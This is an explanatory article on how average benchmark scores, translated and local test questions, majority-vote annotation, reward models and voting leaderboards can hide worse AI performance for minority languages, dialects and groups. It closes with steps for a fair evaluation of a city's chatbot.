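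## How benchmark content and average scores hide group differences

Pruning, rounding and early stopping seem to do little harm when a developer checks only the average score. Developers usually compare finished models by a similar average, which depends on the questions in the test and how much each group's questions count.

### Four summaries of one set of results

Suppose a test has n questions for k groups of users, of which n_g belong to group g, and a model answers S_g percent of that group's questions correctly. One can then report

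- the example-weighted average, Σ (n_g/n) S_g, in which every question counts equally;
- the group-weighted average, (1/k) Σ S_g, in which every group counts equally;
- the worst-group score, which is the lowest S_g;
- the gap, which is the highest S_g minus the lowest.

A benchmark's headline figure is usually one of the two averages. The table compares two imaginary pairs of models, one pair on a test with 90 percent of its questions from the majority group and the other pair on a balanced test.

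| Test | Model | Majority | Minority | Example-weighted average | Group-weighted average | Worst-group score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | X | 92 | 60 | 88.8 | 76 | 60 | 32 |
| 90/10 | Y | 90 | 75 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 75 | 15 |
| 50/50 | X | 96 | 70 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 26 |
| 50/50 | Y | 84 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 80 | 4 |

On the 90/10 test, X leads by 0.3 points, although Y scores 15 points higher for the minority and only 2 points lower for the majority. If the majority supplies a share p of the questions, X's average exceeds Y's by 2p − 15(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 15/17, or about 88 percent, so a slightly more even test would have put Y first.

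On the 50/50 test, the two ways of averaging give the same result, and X still leads. X scores 12 points higher than Y for the majority and 10 points lower for the minority. A developer who wants the highest average will pick X, but one who will not accept a score below 75 for any group has to pick Y. Balancing the test gives each group the same number of questions, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. The gap between the groups' scores is not enough to decide this, because lowering the higher score also closes it.

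### Selecting models by their scores

Keeping whichever model, data mixture or setting scores best works like another round of training, because the developer is looking for

max over m of Σ (n_g/n) S_g(m),

where m stands for the candidate models. The benchmark's shares now play the part that the groups' shares of the training data play in the average loss.

Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to a model. Each change shifts the majority's and the minority's scores by independent random amounts, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer keeps the version with the best average on a test with 90% majority and 10% minority items, the majority gains about 1.9 points on average and the minority gains 0.2. On a test split evenly between the groups, each would gain about 1.3. The first test produces this gap without anyone acting against the minority,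 because the minority's results hardly affect which version the developer keeps.

In practice the shifts are probably correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the majority's and minority's expected gains on the 90/10 test are in the ratio 0.9 + 0.1ρ to 0.1 + 0.9ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, the minority gains a little over half as much as the majority. If the correlation is below −1/9, the minority's expected score falls with every round of selection. Selecting on an average is therefore fairly harmless when most improvements help everyone, but it harms the minority when the groups compete, for example for a small model's capacity.

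In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, choosing model versions by average accuracy lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 10 to 24 points, so the effect can be large. The evidence is weaker for multilingual models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) states that developers use multilingual benchmarks to allocate resources as well as to measure progress, but it does not study how developers make those decisions.

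A comparison of three open models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that does not, shows how choosing a model by its benchmark score could go wrong. The reasoning versions did far better on MT-AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems translated into many languages. On LMArena, the voting leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, users who wrote in one of seven languages often liked them no better. A developer who used MT-AIME24 to choose a model for those users would have paid for reasoning that the users did not value. The comparison covered only six versions, so it illustrates the problem more than it establishes a general finding.

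### Translated questions

Developers often use translations of the MMLU exam questions to test models in languages other than English. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 2,850 of the original English questions, 50 from each subject, and mark those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators read each question, and the majority decided whether it was marked.

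By this standard, 28 percent of the questions were culturally sensitive. Among those tied to a region, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. Among those tied to a culture, 86.5 percent concerned Western culture and 1.1 percent African cultures. Some ethics questions explicitly ask about moral standards in the United States. A Yoruba translation of a question about American law tests whether a model can use its knowledge of American law in Yoruba, but a Nigerian user cannot learn from the score how much the model knows about Nigerian law.

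Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, the neutral questions produced 3.4 changes of rank on average and the sensitive ones 5.7. They take this as a sign that cultural content distorts rankings, but the neutral questions make up 72 percent of the sample, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the overall one. The humanities also supply 56 percent of the sensitive questions and 10 percent of the neutral ones, so some of the changes may only mean that certain models are better at history than at chemistry.

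Translation also adds errors. In the improved collection that Singh and colleagues released, professionals translated or corrected the questions for 14 languages and volunteers did so for 11, but the questions for 16 others are still machine-translated. Mistranslated questions lower a model's score even when it handles the language well. Machine translation tends to be worst for languages with little text, so machine-translated tests may exaggerate how much worse models perform in those languages.

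A translated test can also miss a gap between languages. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted by hand the mistakes that a reasoning version of Qwen3 made in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, every mistake in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning, not from misreading the question. The models they examined did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. Across the six versions, scores on MT-AIME24 closely followed scores on an English mathematics test, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

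They conclude that such benchmarks measure mathematics and factual recall instead of command of a language. This is a good reason not to use them to decide which of two models is better in Thai. It is a weaker objection to comparing one model's scores in Thai and English, because the model's mathematical ability is the same in both, so any large difference must come from the language or the translation. But equal scores show only that the model understood the questions, not that it can write a clear letter in Thai.

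### Local questions and untested languages

The alternative to translation is to write questions in each language from the start. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), a review of benchmarks, gives the example of INCLUDE, which draws on local exams and so covers local history, politics and geography. This removes the American content, but the questions no longer match across languages, so the languages are no longer comparable. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that if the German questions are about the driving test and the French questions are about something else, the scores mix skill in a language with the difficulty of a topic. Local questions also still test factual knowledge, since over 96 percent of the Qwen3 model's mistakes on INCLUDE in Bengali and Chinese came from missing facts.

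Translated questions that don't depend on a particular culture are better for comparing languages, while local questions are better for testing whether a model knows what people in a place need it to know. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions separately, which at least avoids combining them in a single average.

Languages that a benchmark doesn't test have no effect on its average score. Global-MMLU covers 42 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak, which is many for a benchmark. Selection criteria can also favour standardised languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested grammar and translation in 30 languages, including small ones such as Fijian and Dzongkha, but was limited to languages with a settled spelling, a widely recognised standard and an institution that maintains it. These criteria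 excluded Kurdish, which tens of millions of people speak, because it has two competing standards and two writing systems.

The rules make sense for a grammar test, which needs sentences that educated speakers agree are right or wrong. But the researchers acknowledge that the rules favour languages with state support. Languages without it are also likely to have less text online, so the speakers whom models probably serve worst are the hardest to include in a test.

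Some organisations want to use the practice of choosing models by their benchmark scores to help speakers of neglected languages. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) describes a goal set in September 2026 by 60 organisations, including leading AI labs. Their shared statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for benchmarks in these languages and for steps to ensure that model-makers use them. If developers improve what they measure, a published score for Quechua gives them a reason to improve their models' performance in that language.

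### Five kinds of Chinese

Chinese has many benchmarks, but most treat it as one language, so a single score can hide differences between groups of speakers. For *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia wrote questions about expressions used in their own region, and specialists in Chinese linguistics checked them. The finished test has 2,607 questions. In one, a speaker remembers always ordering a cup of "kick ball" at the coffee shop as a child. In Malaysia and Singapore this can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink, but a reader who knows only the standard sense will think of football. A question can have more than one right option, and a model gets credit only for choosing all of the right options and no others.

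The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by four of the eleven models, by all eleven on average, and by people. The last column gives each region equal weight.

| | Mainland China | Taiwan | Malaysia | Hong Kong | Singapore | Group-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 42.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 57.7 | 69.9 |
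| SEA-LION-27B | 67.7 | 74.2 | 61.5 | 8.5 | 36.9 | 49.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.6 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 35.6 | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| Average of 11 models | 58.1 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 48.8 |
| People | 85.6 | 83.4 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

The models averaged 60.9 percent on the questions from Taiwan and 31.5 percent on those from Singapore. People scored 83.4 and 79.5 percent on the same questions, so the Singapore questions do not seem much harder for humans. Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the questions from some regions had more options or more correct answers, but neither difference fully explained the gaps.

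DeepSeek-V3.1 leads GPT-5.1 by 1.6 points on the group-weighted average, which counts each region equally, but its worst-group score is 15 points lower. The lead is small enough to be due to chance, while the difference in Singapore is not. Weighting the regions by population instead would put GPT-5.1 ahead by about 2 points, because mainland China would decide almost the whole result. SEA-LION and Ministral resemble the imaginary models X and Y more closely. SEA-LION is one point ahead on the average, but its worst-group score is 8.5, compared with 32.4 for Ministral.

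A score of 8.5 percent is below chance. With three options there are seven possible sets of answers, so blind guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time. A model that scores lower probably has a systematic habit, such as choosing one option when two are correct, in addition to any trouble with Hong Kong vocabulary. Several weaker models score below chance, which makes the 29.4-point average hard to interpret. The gap between Taiwan and Singapore in the two strongest models is more informative, at 19.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 39.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

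Part of the problem is how models use what they know. Telling five of the models to answer as an expert raised their accuracy on the Singapore questions by 3.8 points on average, more than on the Taiwan or mainland China questions, but this closed only a small part of the gap. GLM-4, a mid-ranking model, often did not know the local expressions. Among the questions it got wrong, it explained these expressions correctly 40 percent of the time for Singapore, compared with 59 percent for Taiwan. Both of the tested models built for Southeast Asia also did poorly, scoring below 37 percent on the Singapore questions.

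Zheng and colleagues do not determine whether the gap comes from a shortage of regional text in training or from later tuning that favours the meanings used in larger regions. They also chose expressions that outsiders would misunderstand, so the gap would be smaller for a Singaporean who asks in standard Chinese. An ordinary Chinese benchmark would show neither the gap nor which model handles local speech better.

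### How large the gaps are now

Training text is still very unevenly distributed across languages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). The article concludes that models are often inaccurate in the languages of poorer countries, but it infers this from the shortage of text rather than measuring accuracy. Results from direct measurements are more varied.

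On exam questions, the best models have almost closed the gap with English in the languages that developers report. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists four current models' Global-MMLU scores as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
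| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

For Claude Fable 5.2, even the Yoruba gap is so small that the unscored questions, up to 1.7 percent of the total, could affect it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, the average over the 14 languages other than English is 96.3 percent, which obscures the 87.0 percent in Yoruba. People who choose this cheaper model therefore face a larger language gap, and they may choose it partly because text in their language uses more tokens and so costs more to process.

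Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can also make the gap look smaller than it feels to a user. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly in English, and its Yoruba score is 87 percent of that. It then answers 78.3 percent correctly in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker would see more than twice as many wrong answers as an English speaker (21.7 percent compared with 10 percent).

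The figures also come from the models' highest reasoning setting, and the published list leaves out most of Global-MMLU's languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Somali. Still, such reporting is fairly new. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, a document on the model's testing, was the company's first to compare English with languages that have little available text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language.

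Results from Southeast Asia suggest that whether a model performs equally well across languages depends on the task. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92 percent in mathematics and above 83 percent in science in all twelve Southeast Asian languages tested. The open model Gemma 3 27B fell to 68.8 percent in mathematics in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. Scores for question answering and summarisation were lowest in Burmese, Khmer and Lao.

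Models seem to be worse at writing in a language than at understanding it. To measure this, Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then used three AI graders to compare the two English versions. The graders read only English, so their weakness in the other language could not affect the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 53 models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Languages that made up more of a large web collection tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.86 between a language's score and the logarithm of its share.

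This gap has narrowed. Between the study's earliest models, from 2024, and those from mid-2026, average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the ten languages with the least support and from 0.82 to 0.85 in the nine with the most, excluding English. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in the first group. The gap narrowed partly because high-scoring languages had little room to improve, but the rise from 0.33 to 0.51 is large in itself. Maltese averaged about 0.74 across all the models, although it has one of the smallest shares of web text. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to its being an official EU language, which produces carefully translated documents. This suggests that a modest amount of good text can make up for a small presence on the web.

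Other tests still show severe gaps, mainly in open models. Skorobogat and colleagues used the same there-and-back method on longer passages. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 for widely used languages and below 50 for languages with little text. A score under 80 normally means a person should check the translation. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the best open models were almost 99 percent accurate in the languages with the most text. In the languages with the least, the largest model in every family scored between 60 and 69 percent, when guessing would give 50. Versions tuned to act as assistants did worse than untuned ones, with the largest drops in languages with little text.

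### When an average is the right number

One defence of averages is that they are stable. In Burkert and colleagues' grammar test, a model's best and worst scores typically differed by 22 percentage points across three runs on the same 100 sentences in one language. The sentences were unusually hard, chosen because other models had got them wrong, so most tests are steadier. But a developer who reacted to every change in the worst language's score would often be reacting to noise, and averaging over 30 languages cancels much of it. The worst-group score is especially vulnerable to noise, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be lower than any group's true score.

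An average also produces a ranking, which a list of group scores often does not. DeepSeek-V3.1 is ahead of GPT-5.1 in Taiwan, Malaysia and Hong Kong but behind in mainland China and Singapore, so a buyer with users in all five places needs some rule for combining the scores. HELM, a Stanford evaluation project from 2022, already published measures of fairness and robustness alongside accuracy. But people who have to pick one model will combine such numbers anyway, and a published average at least lets readers see the weights.

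The example-weighted average is the correct figure for some decisions. Suppose a company handles 10,000 requests, 90 percent of them from the majority, and an employee corrects every wrong answer at the same cost before a customer sees it. In the first pair of models in the table of imaginary scores, X would make 1,120 errors and Y would make 1,150. X is the better choice, and the minority loses nothing. Researchers testing whether a training method works at all can also start with an average, since there is no need to break down the results by group if the method helps nobody.

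This argument holds only if the test has the same mix of people as the service. If the minority made 20 percent of the requests, X would produce 1,440 errors and Y 1,300. The company could take the test questions from its own records, but those cover only people who already use the service. In May 2025, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as low-income countries, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank report by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026). High data costs and a lack of digital skills explain much of that difference, and poor service in local languages may add to it. A test that copied this pattern of use would give an internet user in a poor country about a fiftieth of the weight of one in a rich country.

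Errors also have to be roughly equally harmful for everyone. They are in the company's case, because an employee catches them. If the answers go straight to patients asking about medicine doses, a model that is right 60 percent of the time for one group may be too dangerous to offer to them, whatever its average score.

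## How human labels and automated graders set a majority standard

A test score also depends on the answer key. Developers can't look up whether a comment is hateful or a chatbot's reply is unsafe, so they usually pay several annotators to label each item and keep the label that most of them chose. A model then loses a point whenever it gives the label that the minority chose.

Suppose 30 percent of annotators belong to one group and the rest to another, everyone within a group agrees, and the two groups disagree on 20 percent of the items. If many annotators label every item and the majority label is used as the correct answer, that answer matches the larger group's view on every disputed item. A model that always agrees with the smaller group scores 80 percent. A second model that agrees with the larger group on all disputed items but gets 15 percent of the undisputed ones wrong scores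 88 percent, although the smaller group would find it right only 68 percent of the time.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most projects use only three to five annotators per item. In a random panel that small, people from the smaller group sometimes outnumber the others by chance.

| Annotators per item | Disputes the smaller group wins | Score of a model matching the larger group | Score of a model matching the smaller group |
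|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 22% | 95.7 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 16% | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| 11 | 8% | 98.4 | 81.6 |
| 101 | 0% | 100.0 | 80.0 |

Adding annotators makes the key more reliable, in that a second panel would more often choose the same labels, but it also widens the gap between the two models from 8 to 20 points. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups removes the gap, since each group then wins half of the disputes and both models score 90. However, the key's labels for the disputed items are then no better than random.

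*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a related problem in training data. Of two posts that contain the same offensive phrase, one may be labelled "hate speech" and the other not, only because different people judged them. A model trained on such labels gets contradictory examples, even if every annotator was consistent.

### How much annotators disagree

Aroyo and colleagues built their dataset to measure disagreement about safety. It includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, from several ethnic and age groups, and had each rate all the conversations. After removing 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 ratings of every conversation. Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

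A safety expert also labelled each conversation. The expert's label differed from the raters' majority label in 34 percent of cases. In 30 percent, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4 percent the reverse happened. Neither label is obviously correct, since the experts belong to the team that writes the rating guidelines. The voting rule may explain part of the difference, because a conversation that 45 percent of raters find unsafe still counts as safe. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so ordinary ones would probably cause less disagreement.

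A model can seem better when its evaluation ignores disagreement among annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a classifier of toxic comments that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the evaluation took account of outvoted annotators' labels.

Two studies that Davani and colleagues cite suggest that annotators divide along group lines, which the evidence above does not show. In one, feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with ordinary crowd workers about hate speech. In the other, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets interpreted those tweets differently from graduate students. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that the majority label may be systematically wrong when the people a statement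 targets are a minority of the annotators. They may recognise an insult that the other annotators miss, but be outvoted.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. Whether it does depends on whom a project recruits. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, only 25 of the 104 raters were white, too few to decide a vote alone.

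### Alternatives to a single answer key

One option is to keep the full distribution of labels. A disputed item in the example would then be labelled "70 percent yes, 30 percent no", and a model would do best by predicting those percentages, just as a reward model does best by reproducing the pooled preference. This records that people disagree, but Gordon and colleagues object that it does not record who disagrees, so a united group of 30 percent looks the same as 30 percent of people who made unrelated mistakes.

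Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's label instead of the majority label. The model processes each text once and has a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. To compare it with an ordinary model trained on majority labels, they took the majority vote of its 18 predictions. The new model scored 59.5 and the ordinary one 57.3 on a measure that combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged. The new model took about two minutes longer to train.

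This comparison still treated the majority label as the correct answer, so it shows that modelling individuals need not reduce accuracy, but not that the model served outvoted annotators better. The new model scored 63.2 on individual annotators' labels, though the paper has no comparable figure for the ordinary model. On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators had marked emotions in Reddit posts, the new model did worse than the ordinary one for four of the six emotions, apparently because some annotators had labelled too few posts. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels each, it did slightly better for four of the six.

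Separate predictions can also help catch errors, because the final label for a Gab post was more likely to be wrong when its 18 predictions were split. The variance, which is 0 when all the predictions agree and 0.25 when they split evenly, averaged 0.170 for wrong labels and 0.049 for correct ones. A company could therefore send posts with split predictions to a human moderator.

More recent work has tried to make the same idea work with fewer labels per person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which gives every output more training examples. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) applies the separate-output design to sexism in several Arabic dialects, where the same three annotators labelled all the texts in a dialect. It also describes a method that gives the model a learned profile of each annotator, which improved results on six of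 eight datasets.

A developer can also make a separate answer key for each group and report both scores. In the example, a model that matches one group would score 100 on that group's key and 80 on the other's. Separate keys require several annotators from each group for every item, so a panel of three is too small.

A website has to either delete a comment or leave it up, so reporting two scores does not help it decide. For such decisions, Gordon and colleagues propose that developers openly choose a jury of annotators. Their system predicts how every annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the jury's make-up, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system then repeatedly draws juries of matching annotators, averages each jury's predicted ratings and takes the median of these averages. It can also find the smallest change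 in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

Averaging the jurors' ratings lets a united group move the result with even a few seats. If each juror had one yes-or-no vote instead, the group would have no effect until it held half of the seats.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the original annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. This shows how much the choice of panel matters, but without a neutral answer key, nobody can say how many of these changes were improvements. The large increase in the non-binary share also suggests that the dataset had very few non-binary annotators, so the juries probably relied repeatedly on the same few people's predicted opinions.

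### Telling a minority judgement from a mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that preserving every label also preserves annotators' mistakes, which majority voting is meant to remove. *Beyond Majority Voting* lists three sources of disagreement: poor task design or careless work, ambiguous texts, and real differences in perspective.

Looking at who dissents can help show whether disagreement among raters is random. Suppose 100 people rate a comment, 30 of them belong to a minority group, and 30 of the 100 dissent. If the dissent is random, about 9 of the dissenters should come from that group. If all 30 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. Three ratings per item are too few for this test on a single comment, but it can work over a whole dataset when each annotator labels many posts, as the Gab annotators did, with an average of about 4,800 each.

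Asking the same annotators to label an item again helps separate careless errors from real disagreement, because errors tend to change on a second reading while opinions mostly stay the same. Gordon and colleagues report that in one toxicity dataset, even after adjusting for such errors, over a third of annotators on average disagreed with a given "toxic" label.

Predictability is a third sign that disagreements between annotators are not just random slips, because nobody can predict a random slip from the text of a comment. Gordon and colleagues' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one rating for everybody. Part of this improvement may only reflect that some people are stricter than others. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each annotator made predictions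 of individual ratings far more accurate. Consistent differences in strictness are a weaker reason to keep separate labels than differences over which comments are worse.

Developers can also look for careless behaviour directly. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This probably catches many inattentive raters, but it could also remove someone who sincerely found every conversation safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

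Agreement within a group is not a straightforward test, because the result depends on how agreement is measured. In one dataset of conversations rated for safety, white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer, while Latino raters agreed most on a reliability measure that corrects for chance agreement. A group that answers "safe" most of the time will often score high on the first measure even if its members pay little attention to the conversations.

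Annotators can be perfectly consistent and still prejudiced. Those who marked almost all the African American English tweets in Gupta and colleagues' data as toxic, for example, could easily pass every check above. These checks can rule out carelessness, but a developer still needs a reason to give a particular group's view more weight, such as its members' knowledge of insults aimed at them.

### Reward models as graders of dialect

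Developers increasingly use models for grading, and reward models are the most consequential example. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the questions and answers in the dialect, following grammar and pronunciation rules that its speakers had checked. A reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher.

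All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal when asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Tuning a language model with such scores could make it less safe, as well as less helpful, for people who write in the dialect.

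Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in both varieties. All 17 reward models scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But speakers had rated texts from the pronunciation software only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets, without a question to answer, unlike the material that reward models normally score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general preference for standard English.

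Yang kept the answer identical and changed only the dialect of the question. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the differences were at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any task. On average, they favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. When Yang presented each word alone, words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones. Together, the two studies suggest that using the dialect in the answer lowers scores more than using it in the question.

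When a question was in African American English, all 17 reward models in Mire and colleagues' tests also scored a reply in standard English above one in the same dialect. This may not be a fault, since they cite a study in which African American English speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A user may well want a reply in standard English, but does not benefit when a reward model picks the worse of two answers because of the dialect.

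### Models that judge writers and speakers

Some companies use language models to assess people, such as job applicants or prospective tenants. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, based on a method from the 1960s in which listeners rate the same speaker using different accents. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly ten open models associated the writers, as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, with words such as "reliable" or "shady".

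More than half a million scored judgements showed that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier comparisons of standard and African American English could not separate a dialect's prestige from the race it suggests. Comparing two Nigerian varieties helps to separate these factors, because the varieties differ in prestige but suggest the same country.

Orji slightly overstates the case in saying that any difference in the responses must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same. Versions with the same meaning can still differ in length, formality and how well a model understands them, and Nigerian Pidgin is much further than Nigerian Standard English from the English in most training text. The bias may harm a tenant just as much whether the model has misunderstood the text or learned a stereotype, but the two problems need different remedies.

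Similar results exist for German. In a study reported by AIhub, ten language models evaluated texts in seven regional dialects and their Standard German translations. The models associated the dialects with negative traits, and the bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. Part of the bias therefore comes from the dialect's name rather than from unfamiliar spelling.

Speech is harder to match, since two people never say a sentence in the same way. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) uses voice cloning to produce the same words in six accents and compares the advice speech models give in reply. An automated judge rated replies to Eastern European accents lowest for helpfulness. These replies won 31.6 percent of comparisons and lost to the replies for every other accent. The replies were equally polite, with 88 percent of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie, so a user would have no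 obvious sign of worse treatment.

The size of this effect depends on how the judge compares replies. When it picked the best and worst reply in a group instead of comparing two at a time, its results did not differ significantly between mainstream American English and any other accent.

In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners found cloned voices easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. A test with cloned voices could therefore underestimate the disadvantage of people with strong accents.

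*VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of real speakers instead. In a check with 24 speakers of English as a second language, the average accent bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates. The lower score is somewhat reassuring about hiring, although even a small bias matters when one system screens thousands of applicants. The models ranked similarly from least to most biased on two sets of recordings (rank correlation 0.76), so the differences between them are probably not due to the choice of speakers.

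### Who votes on public leaderboards

Preference leaderboards such as LMArena rank models by people's votes instead of an answer key. Visitors write a question, compare the answers of two models and vote for the one they like better. The voters are people who chose to visit the site, not a sample selected to represent the public.

A model's win rate weights each group by its share of the votes, just as a benchmark's average weights groups by their share of the questions. Suppose the majority prefers model X to model Y 55 percent of the time and the minority prefers it only 30 percent of the time. If the minority casts 10 percent of the votes, X wins with 52.5 percent. With the same models and preferences, the two tie if the minority casts 20 percent of the votes, and Y wins if it casts 30 percent.

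A model's win rate is the share of past votes that its answers won. Each vote counts equally, so someone who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once. Voters also choose the questions, so the win rate reflects what frequent visitors ask as well as what they like. It can be a good guide for a company whose customers resemble those visitors.

People whom current models serve badly have less reason to visit a site where users vote on models, like the users who leave in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. Their absence raises the win rates of models that serve everyone else. The site can partly correct for this by publishing separate results by language, which it can identify from the text of each question. It would usually have to ask voters for their age, income or country.

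## What an evaluation that is fair to minority groups requires

Publishing separate results for each language helps, but someone still has to decide which other groups to test, how many questions each group needs and what score is too low. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. Its staff could evaluate a model in six steps:

1. Name the use and the harm. Here, a wrong answer can cost a family its rent money.
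2. Choose the groups together with the people affected.
3. Collect questions that are comparable across groups.
4. Report each group's score with its uncertainty.
5. Set the rule for passing before anyone runs the test.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the model.

What to measure depends on which harm the city wants to prevent. If it is mainly worried about wrong answers, it can measure accuracy, perhaps counting a false "you don't qualify" more heavily than a vague reply. If it is worried that people will give up, it has to measure how many finish their claims.

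### Choosing groups and questions

A group's weight in the training data is a poor guide to whether a test should include it. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) tests 23 language models for hostile associations with 270 marginalised groups in 25 countries, most of which are Arab. It distinguishes small groups from groups with little power. Black South Africans were the majority under apartheid but had little power, while the Alawites, a small religious minority, ruled Syria until December 2024. Germany's roughly 50,000 Danes are an ethnic minority but are not marginalised, whereas its 2.5 million refugees are.

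Lists of identity groups also transfer poorly from one society to another. An earlier study used the same groups to test Arabic, English and French models, although different groups face discrimination in Arab countries. Elsafoury and Hartmann's own list has a similar weakness, because they translated its disability terms from a British guide. This is a practical reason to involve the people affected. City staff, for example, might list residents by nationality and overlook those who speak Somali well but seldom write it.

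Once the city has its groups, it needs comparable questions. These can match across languages because the same benefit rules apply to everyone in the city. Speakers of each language could write some of the questions and translators could produce the other versions, so that English is not always the original. The questions should also include the language people really use. Elsafoury and Hartmann measured more bias in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, so a test in the formal variety alone would have missed some of it.

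The instructions given with a question also affect the answers. Elsafoury and Hartmann asked Aya, a multilingual model, to label Egyptian Arabic sentences as hateful or not. They counted 99 percent of its answers as hallucinations when the instructions were in Arabic, and 37 percent when they were in English. A bias score based on the remaining 1 percent would mean very little. The city should therefore test the chatbot with the instructions it will have in service, and count unusable answers as failures instead of dropping them.

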